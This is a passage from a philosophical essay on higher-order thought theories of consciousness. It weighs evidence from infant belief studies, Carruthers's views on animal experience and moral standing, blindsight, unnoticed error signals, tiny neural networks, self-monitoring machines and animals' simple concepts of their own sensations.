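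The largest study, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025), tested whether people make an easier distinction, between someone who knows a fact and someone who doesn't. In the study, 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months watched an animated game of hide-and-seek. Adults expected the chaser to head for the hiding place when the chaser knew where it was, but not otherwise. Toddlers looked towards the hiding place in both cases, and did so *more* when the chaser didn't know.

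It's not clear what to make of this. Zimmer, who worked on the study, suggests that the animations might be responsible. The timing differed between the two conditions, and the chaser's back-and-forth movements may have made one condition harder to follow. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, point to a more general problem. An infant who looks longer at something could be surprised, interested or confused, and testing more infants does not reveal which.

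Poulin-Dubois and colleagues describe an experiment that closely followed Onishi and Baillargeon's scenario but replaced the actor with a toy crane. Infants showed the same pattern of looking. They might think that cranes have beliefs, but a simpler explanation is that the pattern had little to do with beliefs in either experiment.

Infants may still know something about what other people know. In another experiment by Powell and colleagues, an experimenter left a toy in a box and went away, and a second experimenter moved it to another box. The first experimenter came back and tugged at the empty box, which was locked. Of 94 infants, 59 (63%) went to the box with the toy instead of the one she was tugging. They could have done this just by realizing that she didn't know where the toy was, without attributing a false belief to her. *A theoretically driven meta-analysis of implicit theory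 of mind studies* supports this reading, finding that the results that replicate mostly concern knowledge rather than false belief.

So there is currently no good experimental reason to think that infants have a concept of belief as such. This removes what would have been the best evidence against the second premise, but it does not establish the premise.

### Thinking about one's own mind

All of these experiments are about other people's minds, whereas a higher-order thought is about one's own. To pass the standard false-belief task, a child has to follow a story, remember who saw what, and set aside her own knowledge of where the toy is, none of which she has to do to think that her knee hurts.

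Carruthers has argued that the abilities to think about one's own mind and about other minds go together. Abbate explains how Evans's generality constraint, the principle that thinkers can recombine their concepts, supports this. If an animal can think that it is walking, that a fox is walking, and that it is in pain, it should also be able to think that the fox is in pain. If this is right, a creature that cannot think about other minds cannot think about its own either.

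Rocco Gennaro and Michael Ridge reply that to have a higher-order thought, a creature need only distinguish itself from other things, which need not have minds. Alvin Goldman holds that people attribute mental states to themselves before they can attribute them to others.

Even if Carruthers is right, his argument doesn't make the false-belief task a good test of higher-order thought. A child could be capable of thinking that a fox is in pain and still be wrong every time about when it is in pain or what it will do next.

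Some evidence suggests that children are no better with their own beliefs than with other people's. In 1988, Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington showed children a candy box that turned out to contain pencils. Many three-year-olds then said they had thought all along that it contained pencils. This is a striking mistake about their own minds, and it doesn't involve anyone else's perspective. But it concerns a belief the child no longer has and must remember, unlike a pain that is happening now.

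Children also talk about their own minds before they can pass the standard task. According to Zimmer, they start to say what they know and don't know between about two and a half and three. In one of Zimmer's studies, 27-month-olds heard that one character "knows" where an object is and that another "thinks" it is somewhere else. Before anyone asked them a question, they tended to look at the box chosen by the character who "knows". This suggests that children have some understanding of mental words by 27 months, but that is still more than two years after birth.

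*Toddlers' visual exploration during decisions predicts uncertainty monitoring* (Leckey, 2024) cites evidence that even six-month-olds look longer at a parent when something violates their expectations about the world. But like the device that declined to answer when its reading was close to zero, these infants may be responding to a strange event without representing their own uncertainty about it.

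So for newborns, the second premise rests mainly on how much the demanding notion requires. Nothing newborns do suggests that they have concepts of mental states as such. They don't do very much, so the lack of evidence counts for less than it would with a four-year-old. But a defender who says that newborns have these concepts still needs a positive reason, and the infant experiments no longer provide one.

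### Carruthers on animal experience

A defender could instead accept the second premise and reject the first. Carruthers did this for many years. In 2005 he argued that if chimpanzees can't think about mental states, then on a higher-order thought theory probably no animals besides humans have conscious experiences. He added that he had no stake in the answer and would happily say that chimpanzees or dolphins have conscious experiences too if they turned out to have such thoughts.

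Carruthers admits that this conflicts with what most people believe about animals. He explains the belief as an illusion produced by imagination. People rightly think that a dog sees and smells things, so they try to imagine its perceptions "from the inside". But whatever they imagine in this way has the features of conscious experience, because the imagined images are themselves conscious. So people would come to believe that the dog has conscious experiences whether or not it does.

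It is reasonable to say that imagining a dog's experience is not evidence that the dog has any, if the result would be the same whether or not the dog had any. But that doesn't show that the dog has none. People also imagine each other's experiences in the same way, and Carruthers does not think that belief in other people's experiences is groundless. He could say that other people provide extra evidence by talking about their experiences, but a two-year-old who says her knee hurts provides some of that evidence too. And a newborn has much the same kind of body and brain as people who can talk, so belief in its experiences doesn't rest on imagination alone.

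Robert Lurz objected that people have a better reason for attributing experiences to animals. We explain other people's behavior by citing their conscious experiences, as when we say that someone picked one tomato over another because of her experience of its rich red color. Animals do many of the same things, such as choosing ripe fruit, so we have the same reason to explain their behavior this way.

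Carruthers replies that the shopper's experience is conscious, but that its being conscious doesn't explain why she chooses the tomato. She chooses it because she sees that it is red, believes that red tomatoes are ripe, and wants a ripe one. A monkey may choose a fruit for the same reasons. If the shopper's perception had represented the red of the tomato without representing that it *seemed* red to her, she would still have picked the same tomato.

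This reply shows that Carruthers's position is consistent, but it won't persuade many of his opponents. Dretske and Tye think that a perception of red that is available for beliefs and decisions is a conscious experience if it has the right kind of content. On their view, the part of the explanation that the shopper and the monkey share already includes consciousness. Carruthers can treat consciousness as an extra only by assuming something like a higher-order theory.

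He has a separate argument for such a theory, based on research by David Milner and Melvyn Goodale. They proposed that people have two visual systems, one that guides movements from moment to moment and another that supports recognition, memory and planning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their patient D.F., who could not tell which way a slot was oriented but could post a letter through it almost normally. Her visual system must have represented the slot's orientation to guide her hand, yet she seems to have had no experience of it.

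First-order theorists can say that D.F.'s perception was unconscious because she couldn't use it to form beliefs or make plans. Carruthers finds it mysterious why being available for beliefs and plans should make a perception feel like anything. On his own theory, being available to higher-order thought gives a perception a second content, so that it represents both red and *seeming* red. But one could also ask why this second content should make the perception feel like anything. He may have a better answer than first-order theorists do, but it would have to be much better to outweigh the evidence that newborns feel pain.

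We can reasonably be less certain about animals. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* (Paul, Sher and colleagues, 2020) treats an emotion as a bundle of loosely connected parts, which include changes in behavior, in the body and in attention as well as a conscious feeling. When a rat freezes and its heart races, a researcher can measure those changes directly, but the measurements don't establish whether the rat feels fear. The standard way to find out in humans is to ask, which isn't possible with rats. This is a good reason to be cautious about applying the first premise to rats, but not a reason to believe that they feel nothing.

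Carruthers has since given up his higher-order theory. In *Human and Animal Minds* (2019), he defends a first-order theory on which perceptions are conscious when the brain broadcasts their nonconceptual contents to many other systems, such as those for memory, reasoning and decision-making. In 2005 he had said that animals might well broadcast information in this way and still have no experiences.

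He argues that for many animals there is no fact of the matter about whether they have experiences, even though his new theory might seem to imply that they do. He thinks the concept of experience comes from our own case, and that nothing settles whether it applies to a mind only partly like ours. If he is right, the critic would do better to base the argument on human infants, though a newborn's mind is also only partly like an adult's.

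### Experience as something acquired

Daniel Dennett also doubted that animals have experiences like ours, though not on the basis of higher-order thought theory. He held that there is something it is like to be a creature only if its mind is organized in a way that gives it powers such as reflecting on and re-representing its own information. Humans develop this organization quickly, with much help from language and culture, and he thought other species have at most something roughly similar. As Abbate mentions, Dennett also thought philosophers wrongly assume that all pain is *experienced* pain.

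Dennett did not think a sharp line separates creatures with experiences from creatures without them. He could therefore say that the younger an infant is, the less there is to its pain. This avoids the odd result that pains begin to hurt on some particular day, but it still means that a newborn's pain hardly counts as an experience, or that there is no definite answer to whether it does. The critic takes it as a plain fact that the heel prick hurts. Dennett would not have granted that this is a plain fact, because he was suspicious of the idea of a feeling that is separate from everything it enables a creature to do.

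Cleeremans, whose paired networks inspired the work of Kanai and colleagues, agrees that consciousness is acquired, and thinks more specifically that the brain *learns* to be conscious. At first, the brain's representations affect behavior, but it has no information about them. It gradually learns to predict its own activity, and so builds representations of its representations. It learns this from interactions within itself, between the creature and the world, and between the creature and other people. For example, an infant who tries to work out what a parent will do may develop a model of the parent's mind that also helps the infant understand its own.

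Cleeremans's metarepresentations don't require concepts of mental states as such, so he isn't committed to the demanding notion. But his theory raises the same problem about newborns in a different form. If experience depends on what the brain has learned about itself, then a one-hour-old baby can't have learned much, and has learned almost nothing from other people. He could say that enough learning takes place in the womb. That may be true, but then learning from other people isn't necessary for pain, although it might still explain why adults have richer experiences than infants.

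Each theory starts from a claim about what consciousness is, and implies that newborns have little or none. Neither gives a new reason to think that newborns feel nothing. Someone who is already sure that newborns feel pain will treat this implication as a problem for the claim.

### Whether an unfelt pain matters

If newborns and animals lacked conscious experiences, there would be a question about whether hurting them was still wrong. Abbate points out that most accounts of animal ethics base moral standing on sentience, the capacity to feel things. In 1989, Carruthers concluded that animals' pains give us no real reason for sympathy, because those pains are unconscious.

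He later changed his mind about this as well, and by 2005 he thought morality might look the same whichever theory of consciousness is true. He suggested that sympathizing with a creature that has no conscious experiences seems wrong only because we find it so hard to imagine pains and disappointments that aren't conscious.

In other papers, he developed the argument that frustrating a creature's desires can harm it. A dog with a broken leg perceives the damage, dislikes it and wants it to stop. These states are about its leg, so the dog can have them without thinking about its own mind. If frustrating the dog's desires harms it, the dog is harmed even if it has no conscious experience of pain.

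A frustrated desire can plausibly be bad for someone who never feels disappointed. Suppose a novelist badly wants her last manuscript to survive, and it burns in a fire that she never hears about. Many people would say that something bad has happened to her. But she is a conscious person who cared about her book. It is harder to say that a frustrated desire is bad for a creature that has never felt anything.

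Suppose a drug removes all of a patient's conscious experience during an operation but leaves his desires unchanged, so that he still struggles and wants the surgeon to stop. If frustrated desires are all that matters, this drug is no better for him during the operation than no drug. Yet most people would surely want it if they had no other anaesthetic and were certain it worked.

Carruthers could reply that we can't trust this judgment, because we are bad at imagining unconscious pain. We imagine the patient as either suffering or asleep, and he is neither. That is a fair point, but it equally weakens Carruthers's own judgment that the unconscious dog is harmed.

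His view may also have larger consequences than he suggests. He thinks even insects perceive and have beliefs. If they also have desires, and frustrating a desire is always a harm, then swatting a fly harms it. A robot with beliefs and desires but no experiences might be harmed in the same way. He could say these harms are very small. He could also say only some kinds of desire count, but then he would need to explain which kinds without relying on how anything feels.

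In practice, uncertainty achieves some of what Carruthers wants his argument to achieve. Someone who is 80% sure that pigs feel nothing still thinks there is a 20% chance that they feel something, and that is plenty of reason not to hurt them for fun. Abbate hedges differently, arguing that if animals turn out to have higher-order thoughts, they probably count as conscious on other theories too, because those theories usually require less. She warns that having such thoughts might seem to make animals morally responsible for what they do, but answers that responsibility also requires a belief that it is right or wrong to affect another creature's mental states.

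The moral question also affects how strong the first premise is. Some people believe that animals have conscious experiences partly because they are certain that it is wrong to torture a dog. If Carruthers is right that torturing the dog would be wrong even if it had no conscious experiences, their certainty is not evidence that the dog has them. They would have to rely instead on the dog's behavior, its brain and its similarity to us.

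## Detecting something without experiencing it

If detecting one of your own states is enough for a higher-order thought, as the thin notion holds, a single counterexample that meets three conditions can refute the theory.

1. A system is in a mental state.
2. The system detects that state.
3. The state is not conscious.

Critics often offer examples that fit only a looser description, in which a system detects something without experiencing it. A thermostat detects the temperature of a room. People with a certain kind of brain damage can guess which letter is in front of them while insisting that they see nothing. But higher-order thought theory never implied that detecting things in the world is enough for experience. On the theory, a perception without a higher-order thought is unconscious, so a defender would expect such cases.

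### Perception without experience

Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, describe a thermostat as a network of two neurons. One responds to the temperature and signals the other, which switches the heater on or off. The thermostat is a good counterexample to their target, theories that explain consciousness by a loop of perception and action. It is a poor one to higher-order thought theory, because the second neuron's function is to control the heater, not to report on the first neuron. The second neuron would have a thought about the first only if every effect were a thought about its cause. Tomasik (2014) points out that some loose definitions of self-reflection do imply this, but even the thin notion can avoid it by requiring that a signal have the function of monitoring.

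The best-known human case is blindsight. People with damage to part of the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in the corresponding part of their visual field. When asked to guess, however, they are remarkably good at telling a horizontal grating from a vertical one, or an X from an O. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can also reach for objects in that area with around 80% of normal accuracy or better, and catch a ball thrown from the blind side. But they don't use this information spontaneously. The philosopher Ned Block mentions the psychologist Anthony Marcel's observation that a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind field.

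Patient D.F. can post a letter through a slot but can't say which way the slot is oriented. Similarly, she does no better than chance at telling apart rectangular blocks of very different sizes, yet when she picks one up, her reach and grip are almost indistinguishable from anyone else's. She still sees colors and textures almost normally, and can sometimes recognize a banana from its yellow skin without seeing whether it is straight or curved.

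Experimenters can also produce unconscious perception in healthy people. *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) describes one design in which an arrow appears very briefly, and a second arrow with a gap in the middle follows and masks it. Observers report which way the second arrow points. They answer faster when the first arrow pointed the same way, even though they did not consciously see it. With the right delay between the two arrows, people see the first one on about half of the trials. The display is identical on all of these trials, so it cannot explain why people see the first arrow on some and not on others.

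Higher-order theorists count all of this as evidence for their view. In each case, a perception affects what people do, yet they are unaware of having it. On a masked trial, the observer has a higher-order thought about seeing the second arrow but none about seeing the first. As Schwitzgebel (2026) reports in *AI and Consciousness*, Hakwan Lau also argues that invisible stimuli activate the visual cortex as much as visible ones do in cases where people perform equally well. If so, whether people consciously see a stimulus must depend on something that happens after the visual cortex responds.

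A higher-order thought is only one candidate for what happens later, so the evidence does not favor the theory over every rival. Dretske, for instance, could say that D.F.'s states and those of blindsight patients are too coarse to count as perceptions and are more like unconscious beliefs. Other first-order theorists have said that these perceptions are experiences the subject cannot access. But none of the cases counts against higher-order thought theory.

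Some people doubt that blindsight is unconscious. In *Blindsight is qualitatively degraded conscious vision* (2021), the philosopher Ian Phillips argued that patients have very poor conscious vision in the blind field and are reluctant to call it seeing.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a blank screen produces an internal signal that averages 0, and a faint light produces one that averages 1.5. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 affects both. A cautious patient says "yes, there was a light" only if the signal exceeds 3. Then

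> *P*(yes | light) ≈ 7%
> *P*(yes | blank) ≈ 0.1%

So the patient denies seeing 93% of the lights. But if the light appears in one of two intervals and the patient has to say which, the same weak signal lets them answer correctly about 86% of the time by picking the interval where the signal is stronger.

If caution were the whole explanation, both tasks should give the same figure of 1.5. In 1997, Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey compared the tasks in a patient known as G.Y. and found that he was more sensitive when choosing between two options, which was not true of people with normal vision. Phillips replies that a patient's threshold for saying yes may be unstable as well as high. In the example, a threshold that varied with a standard deviation of 1 would reduce the figure from the yes-or-no task to about 1.06 but would not affect the figure from the two-option task.

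Matthias Michel and Lau replied that Phillips's account fits some studies better than others. They accept that some patients have some awareness of some stimuli, but say this awareness is clearly worse than the patients' ability to discriminate those stimuli would suggest. G.Y. sometimes says that he knows something is there but doesn't see it, a report that both sides can cite as support.

Whether Phillips is right about blindsight matters less for the dilemma than one might expect. If he is, higher-order theorists lose one of their favorite examples, but critics gain nothing, because blindsight would no longer be a case of detection without experience.

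### Computers that read their own memory

A computer that scans its own states is the kind of example we need of detection without experience. Rey concluded that the concept of consciousness is incoherent because he assumed that self-scanning is essential to consciousness. Block replies that we can call self-scanning a kind of consciousness if we like, but that a laptop does it without experiencing anything.

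Schwitzgebel calls the difficulty the "Problem of Minimal Instantiation". Very simple systems seem to meet the stated requirements of many theories of consciousness, and he thinks the problem is especially acute for higher-order theories. Any machine that can read its own registers arguably represents its own processing. If that is higher-order representation, and higher-order representation is enough for consciousness, then most computers are already conscious. A defender can accept this, or reply in one of three ways:

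- the machine's self-representation is of the wrong kind
- the states it represents are of the wrong kind
- consciousness requires some further condition

The second reply is the only one that lets a defender keep the thin notion of thought, but it is harder to sustain than it looks. Suppose a robot has a camera and a register that holds a code meaning there is something red ahead. Another part of the robot reads this register to decide whether to check the camera again. On Rosenthal's definition, a state that is about something is mental, and the register's state seems to be about a red object. A defender could say that the code is about red things only because a programmer chose to use it that way, but this would not apply to a robot that learned its own codes.

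Nobody has a test that shows the robot feels nothing, so the third condition rests on a conviction that it doesn't. Nearly everyone is strongly convinced that laptops feel nothing. People are less sure about more sophisticated machines, and Schwitzgebel argues that we won't know in the near future whether advanced AI systems are conscious. He adds that, on Lau's version of the theory, it would be fairly straightforward to build a conscious robot. The critic's argument is therefore stronger when it uses simple machines.

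Tomasik describes a short program that prints the question "Does it feel like something to see red?" and then prints an answer from a rudimentary function that inspects the program itself. He imagines starting with a human brain and removing, piece by piece, whatever isn't needed for self-reflection, until only something like this program is left. No single step seems to end consciousness, so he prefers to say that it comes in degrees, and that a system has more of it when both its self-reflection and the mind it reflects on are more complex.

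This avoids drawing an arbitrary line, but it doesn't rescue the thin notion. If detecting one's own states contributes almost nothing to consciousness until the rest of the system is complex, then detection alone isn't sufficient for consciousness. A defender of the thin notion would have to say which kind of complexity matters and why.

### Very small networks

Herzog and colleagues make a similar argument about neurons. For each of several popular models of consciousness, they describe a tiny network that meets its requirements and that nobody would want to call conscious. For example, two neurons that excite each other form a recurrent network, and three can fire in synchrony. They say similar considerations apply to metarepresentation but don't describe a network for it.

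Three neurons are enough for a monitoring signal. Suppose neurons A and B both respond to red light, and neuron C fires when only one of them is active. When C fires, the rest of the system stops using the signals from A and B until they match again. C therefore has the function of detecting a fault in the network's own sensors. It can also fail at this, because it doesn't fire if A and B go wrong together. Three neurons are also enough for Shea's kind of nonconceptual metarepresentation, with one each for the expected reward, the actual reward and the error signal.

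Size alone does not seem to make a brain conscious, since a chain of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its neighbors, seems no more likely to be conscious than a chain of three. Herzog and colleagues also argue that cognition is not enough, because a basic calculator can find the square root of 2 better than most people, presumably without experiencing anything. Adding attention may require only one more input, and a network of nine neurons can score highly on a proposed measure of complexity. They think that size, cognition, attention and complexity may all be necessary for consciousness, but that none of them is sufficient.

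Someone could instead accept that tiny networks are very slightly conscious. It is then unclear whether connecting two of them would result in one consciousness, two or more. Doerig and colleagues add that a human brain would contain billions of conscious subsystems, and anyone who accepts this would have to explain why a person seems to have only one stream of experience.

They also present a dilemma for higher-order thought theory. If a higher-order thought is any two-stage computation, every two-stage computer program is conscious. If it is thinking in the everyday sense, the theory doesn't specify which systems other than humans are capable of it. The first half is the sufficiency objection again. The second half is milder than the necessity objection, because the alleged fault is vagueness rather than a wrong answer about newborns. A defender could meet it just by making the theory more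 precise.

Michel and Lau, in *Higher-order theories do just fine*, reply that the small-network argument doesn't apply to Rosenthal's theory, because a higher-order thought has to involve concepts and a handful of neurons probably can't have any. They acknowledge that this depends on what concepts are. The reply is reasonable, since C can signal only a mismatch between A and B, and the network can't use the idea of a fault in any other thought. But it requires abandoning the thin notion of thought, and it means that a newborn must also have concepts if its pain is conscious.

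### Errors that people do not notice

Human examples have advantages over machines and small networks because people certainly have mental states and can usually tell an experimenter whether they noticed something.

When people make a mistake in a simple task, electrodes on the scalp pick up a brief negative voltage, called the error-related negativity, within about a tenth of a second. In 2001, Sander Nieuwenhuis and colleagues looked for it in errors that people hadn't noticed. Participants had to look away from a cue that suddenly appeared to one side. People often glance at the cue first and correct themselves almost at once. After each trial, participants said whether they had made an error, and they failed to notice many of these glances.

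The signal was sizable whether or not participants noticed their errors. A slightly later positive wave was much larger for the errors they noticed, and they slowed down on the next trial only after those errors. So one process in the brain seems to register a mistake even when the person is unaware of it, while another accompanies awareness of the mistake.

The critic should probably say that the signal concerns an unconscious mental state, the motor command that produced the glance. The participants were presumably aware of their intention to look away from the cue. They missed the glance, but a glance is an eye movement rather than a mental state. The signal begins at about the time of the movement, so the brain seems to be checking the command without waiting for feedback. A motor command is about a movement, so it counts as a mental state on Rosenthal's definition.

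Researchers disagree about what the signal indicates. It may come from comparing the response a person made with the one they should have made. Nick Yeung, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen developed a rival account in 2004, in which the signal measures conflict between competing responses, roughly by multiplying their levels of activity. If the commands to look left and right have activities of 0.8 and 0.1, the conflict is 0.08, and if both are at 0.6, it is 0.36. This signal would meet the thin standard, because it detects activity in the person's own motor system. But it wouldn't represent either command as mistaken, so it may not be a metarepresentation.

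An experiment that Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump published in 2010 closely resembles the case of the typist who hits the wrong key. Their program secretly corrected some of the mistakes that skilled typists made and inserted mistakes into words they had typed correctly. The typists believed the screen, taking credit for the corrections and blame for the inserted mistakes. But they slowed down after their real mistakes, including the corrected ones, and not after the inserted ones. Something in them was keeping track of their keystrokes even when they were wrong about what they had typed.

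In 2013, Lucie Charles and colleagues seemed to find the opposite of Nieuwenhuis's result. Their participants judged whether a masked digit was larger or smaller than 5, then said whether they had seen it and whether they thought they had answered correctly. The error-related negativity appeared only when participants had seen the digit.

The two results are compatible because participants were unaware of different things. In the first experiment, they saw the cue and knew where they should look, but did not notice their own glance. In the second, they did not see the digit, so their brains may have had no clear representation of the right answer to compare with the response. The experiments suggest that the signal requires a clear representation of what one should have done, but not awareness of having failed to do it.

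Charles and colleagues also found that even when participants had not seen the digit, they could tell somewhat better than chance whether they had answered correctly. They seem to have been monitoring a perception they did not experience. Alternatively, they may have been responding to the strength of the unconscious signal from the digit, like the device that gave no answer when its reading was near zero. Charles and colleagues similarly suggest that people make a rough statistical estimate of how likely they are to be right.

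Experiments on people can't refute Rosenthal's version of the theory. Experimenters infer that a person did not experience something if the person shows no awareness of it when asked. But according to Rosenthal, people who are unaware of a state have no suitable higher-order thought about it, so he can take any evidence that the motor command was unconscious as evidence that the thought was missing too. The experiments can refute the thin notion by showing that a brain can detect one of its own states while the person remains unaware of it, and they show this fairly well.

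Block imagines a case that is meant to go further. Using the biofeedback and brain-imaging techniques of the distant future, he learns to detect when he is having the Freudian thought that it would be nice to kill his father and marry his mother. He comes to know, without inference or observation, that he is having this thought, yet the thought is still not phenomenally conscious. His detection of it is itself a thought with sophisticated concepts. If the case is possible, even a higher-order thought in the demanding sense isn't sufficient to make a thought phenomenally conscious.

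But Block simply stipulates that the Freudian thought stays unconscious. Rosenthal could reply that if Block really became aware of the thought in a way that seemed direct, it would be conscious like any other thought he notices. It is hard to say what the thought would lack, partly because it is unclear how much experience ordinary thoughts involve. A clearer example would be someone who thinks "I am in pain" on no apparent basis and feels nothing. Critics will find this obviously possible. Rosenthal would say that it seems to this person that they are in pain, and that feeling pain amounts to nothing more, so the example mostly restates the disagreement.

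Block also argues that even if higher-order thoughts and experience always occurred together, some mechanism would have to explain this, and mechanisms break down under extreme conditions. For example, metals that conduct heat well also conduct electricity well, because free electrons carry both, but the correlation fails at extremely high temperatures. This is a good objection to the view that a law of nature connects two separate things. It doesn't work against the view that being conscious just *is* being the object of a suitable thought, because if the two are identical, as water and H₂O are, there is no mechanism linking them that could break down.

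### Monitoring in guessing, learning and conversation

Blindsight would come closer to a counterexample if patients' confidence tracked their accuracy, because they would then seem to be monitoring perceptions they don't experience, but the evidence that it does is weak. In 2007, Navindra Persaud and colleagues asked G.Y. to bet money on his guesses about stimuli in his blind field. He was right about 70% of the time, but he placed the higher bet on only about half of his correct guesses. Someone who knew how well he was doing would have made more money. A close match between confidence and accuracy would have raised a different problem for the critic, because Phillips would expect someone who can dimly see to know when he is right.

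The dopamine signals that Shea discusses in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* occur in humans, other primates, rodents and perhaps insects. If his interpretation is correct, metarepresentation is very common. But the states these signals represent are extremely simple. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* describes the represented state as a single estimate of the reward to expect from a particular behavior, in a system that does not represent what causes what.

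The estimate is about something, so it seems to count as a mental state under Rosenthal's definition. But the animal may also experience something relevant. A monkey that expects juice and doesn't get it may well feel disappointed, and the estimate may be part of what it feels like to expect juice.

One way to avoid this difficulty is to test whether people can learn from cues they don't consciously see. In 2008, Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues reported that they can. Participants decided whether to take a gamble after being shown masked symbols, some of which signaled a win and others a loss. They gradually came to favor the winning symbols, and activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region involved in reward learning, followed the prediction errors from a standard learning model.

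Lina Skora and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023. With the original method, they again found apparent learning, but a separate check could not establish that all the participants had been unaware of the symbols. When they set the display for each participant individually and checked awareness on every trial, they found evidence that people did *not* learn from symbols they hadn't seen. So there isn't yet a convincing human example of a reward prediction error about an expectation that is certainly unconscious.

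Schwitzgebel doubts that all the monitoring people do in ordinary life produces experiences of the states it responds to. People in a conversation, for example, keep track of what they want to convey, what the other person knows about that, and what they both take for granted. A student preparing for a test constantly judges what she knows, where to direct her attention and when to stop. Someone reaching for a cup adjusts the movement faster and in more detail than anyone consciously follows.

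These cases clearly meet the first condition, since aims and knowledge are mental states. The third condition is harder to check. If someone interrupted a speaker to ask what she was trying to get across, she could probably answer, and perhaps she was aware of it all along without dwelling on it. The student's case has a different problem, because she is mostly monitoring stored knowledge, and nobody expects a stored fact to feel like anything while she isn't using it. Reaching is the best of the three cases, but a defender could say that it involves only control of the body and no representation of mental states. Schwitzgebel replies to defenders in general that they then owe a principled account of which processes count.

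In *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (August 2026), Yang argued from evidence of this kind that metarepresentation isn't enough for conscious access. Some of the evidence comes from people who have confidence and error signals but show no explicit awareness of them. Yang cites the experiment by Charles and colleagues here, but it is a doubtful example because the participants' explicit judgments about their errors were better than chance. Yang also cites artificial neural networks, which estimate confidence in their own outputs but, Yang thinks, have no plausible higher-order experience.

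The rest of the evidence comes from animals. Monkeys can decline a trial when they have only weak evidence about what they saw, and researchers have found corresponding confidence signals in parietal and orbitofrontal circuits that help the animal make decisions. Yang considers it implausible that conscious access occurs in these circuits. On Yang's account, access requires the brain to translate graded signals into discrete symbols that it can combine.

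Yang deliberately sets experience aside, so an argument about conscious access does not directly show that any experience is missing. The location of the signals also matters less than it seems to, because a higher-order thought is usually unconscious itself and Rosenthal therefore has no reason to expect it in a circuit that supports conscious access. A counterexample would require the monkey to be monitoring an unconscious perception, but a monkey judging which way some dots are moving presumably sees the dots.

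## Simple concepts of one's own sensations

If higher-order thoughts need concepts, as Michel and Lau hold, then a newborn's pain is conscious only if the newborn has concepts. The usual solution is to say that these concepts are simple enough for infants and many animals to have easily. On this view, higher-order thoughts are still genuine thoughts, made of concepts that a creature can recombine and reason with.

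A concept simple enough for a chicken to have may not be about the chicken's mind. It may be a concept of an injury or a color, and a thought containing it would then be a first-order thought. If a defender of the theory adds whatever would make it a concept of a mental state, the chicken may no longer be able to have it. The dilemma that seemed to be resolved for thoughts would then arise again for concepts.

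### "This is different from that"

In 1996, Gennaro suggested that an animal with no concept of experience could still have indexical thoughts about its experiences. Indexicals are words such as "this" and "here", which refer to different things in different contexts. A monkey looking at ripe and unripe fruit might think *this is different from that*, where "this" refers to its experience of red and "that" to its experience of green.

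The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Gennaro has not explained what makes such a thought higher-order. The two fruits also differ, so the thought would be equally true of them. People usually fix what "this" refers to by having a kind of thing in mind, since someone pointing at a red ball could mean the ball, its color or its shape. But to have *experiences* in mind, a monkey would need the concept of experience, which Gennaro wants to do without. He could say that "this" refers to whatever caused the thought, but the fruit caused it too, by way of the experience.

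A case in which the experiences differ but the objects don't would help separate the two interpretations. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in a lukewarm bowl, the water feels cool to one hand and warm to the other. A monkey in this position might think *this is different from that*, which is false if the thought is about the water and true if it is about the sensations. But we would have reason to think it was about the sensations only if the monkey treated the difference as one in how the water feels, for instance by not moving to the "warmer" side of the bowl. To do that, it would need to distinguish how things seem from how they are, which is close to what the demanding notion requires.

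In 2004, Gennaro allowed that animals lack the concept of *experiencing* green, but thought they might have the simpler concept of *seeing* green. According to the encyclopedia, there is a simple concept of seeing, which depends on tracking where eyes are pointing. But applying it only means thinking that something green is in a creature's line of sight, which attributes no mental state to the creature. Most species are less likely to have a concept of seeing that does attribute a mental state.

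A monkey could apply the line-of-sight concept to itself, but this would not make its seeing conscious, because a green leaf can be in front of its open eyes whether or not it experiences the leaf. The concept also doesn't apply to pain, which has no line of sight.

Gennaro's account of concepts doesn't settle the matter. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he writes that having a concept involves, at minimum, recognizing and understanding things, and that it should enable someone to tell instances from non-instances, as a person with the concept of a tiger can tell tigers from fairly similar animals. That ability can't be enough, or even the parity circuit would have a concept of corrupted data. Having a concept must therefore depend mostly on understanding, and Gennaro would have to say what it takes to understand a pain as a pain.

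Gennaro also needs animals to have some concept of themselves. He uses the term "I-thoughts" for thoughts about oneself or one's own mental states, and he finds evidence of them in scrub jays, birds that hide food and come back for it. In experiments by Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson, jays remembered what they had hidden, where, and how long ago, so they could recover crickets before they spoiled and leave nuts for later. In *Consciousness* (2018), Gennaro takes this to suggest that the birds remember events as parts of their own past. But a jay could do the same without any thought about itself, by remembering that there are five-day-old crickets under a certain bush.

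### Concepts that are easy to learn

In *HOTT and heavy*, Berger and Mylopoulos say that their account, unlike Gennaro's, stays neutral on whether any concepts are innate. They think a creature might learn all its concepts from perceptions that are neither conceptual nor conscious. This avoids a circle, because if the perceptions had to be conscious, the creature would need concepts of them before it could learn any concepts.

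Some concepts may be harder to acquire than others because they depend on more concepts. Nobody can have the concept of a mortgage without concepts of debt and property, whereas the concept of red seems to depend on very few others. If concepts of sensations are more like the concept of red, an animal could acquire them without a concept of belief, which plausibly requires some grasp of truth and error. Many animals could then be aware of their sensations even if few are aware of their thoughts.

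The concept of pain is harder to learn if the animal has to understand pain as a mental state that could occur without injury. But Berger and Mylopoulos say their account is compatible with almost any theory of what makes a concept about a particular thing. On one such theory, a concept is about pain if it stands in the right evolved tracking relation to pain, so the animal need not understand anything about minds. This theory would explain what makes the thought higher-order, which Gennaro's indexicals did not. It would not distinguish a thought from a mere signal, but a defender can add that the animal must be able to use the concept in many different thoughts.

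We would still need evidence that an animal tracks its pain rather than its injury. Painkillers could help separate the two. Gennaro mentions that chickens with certain crippling conditions choose feed containing a painkiller far more often than feed without it. The drug eases the pain but doesn't cure the lameness, so if a chicken thinks "this feed stops this", the second "this" most plausibly refers to the pain.

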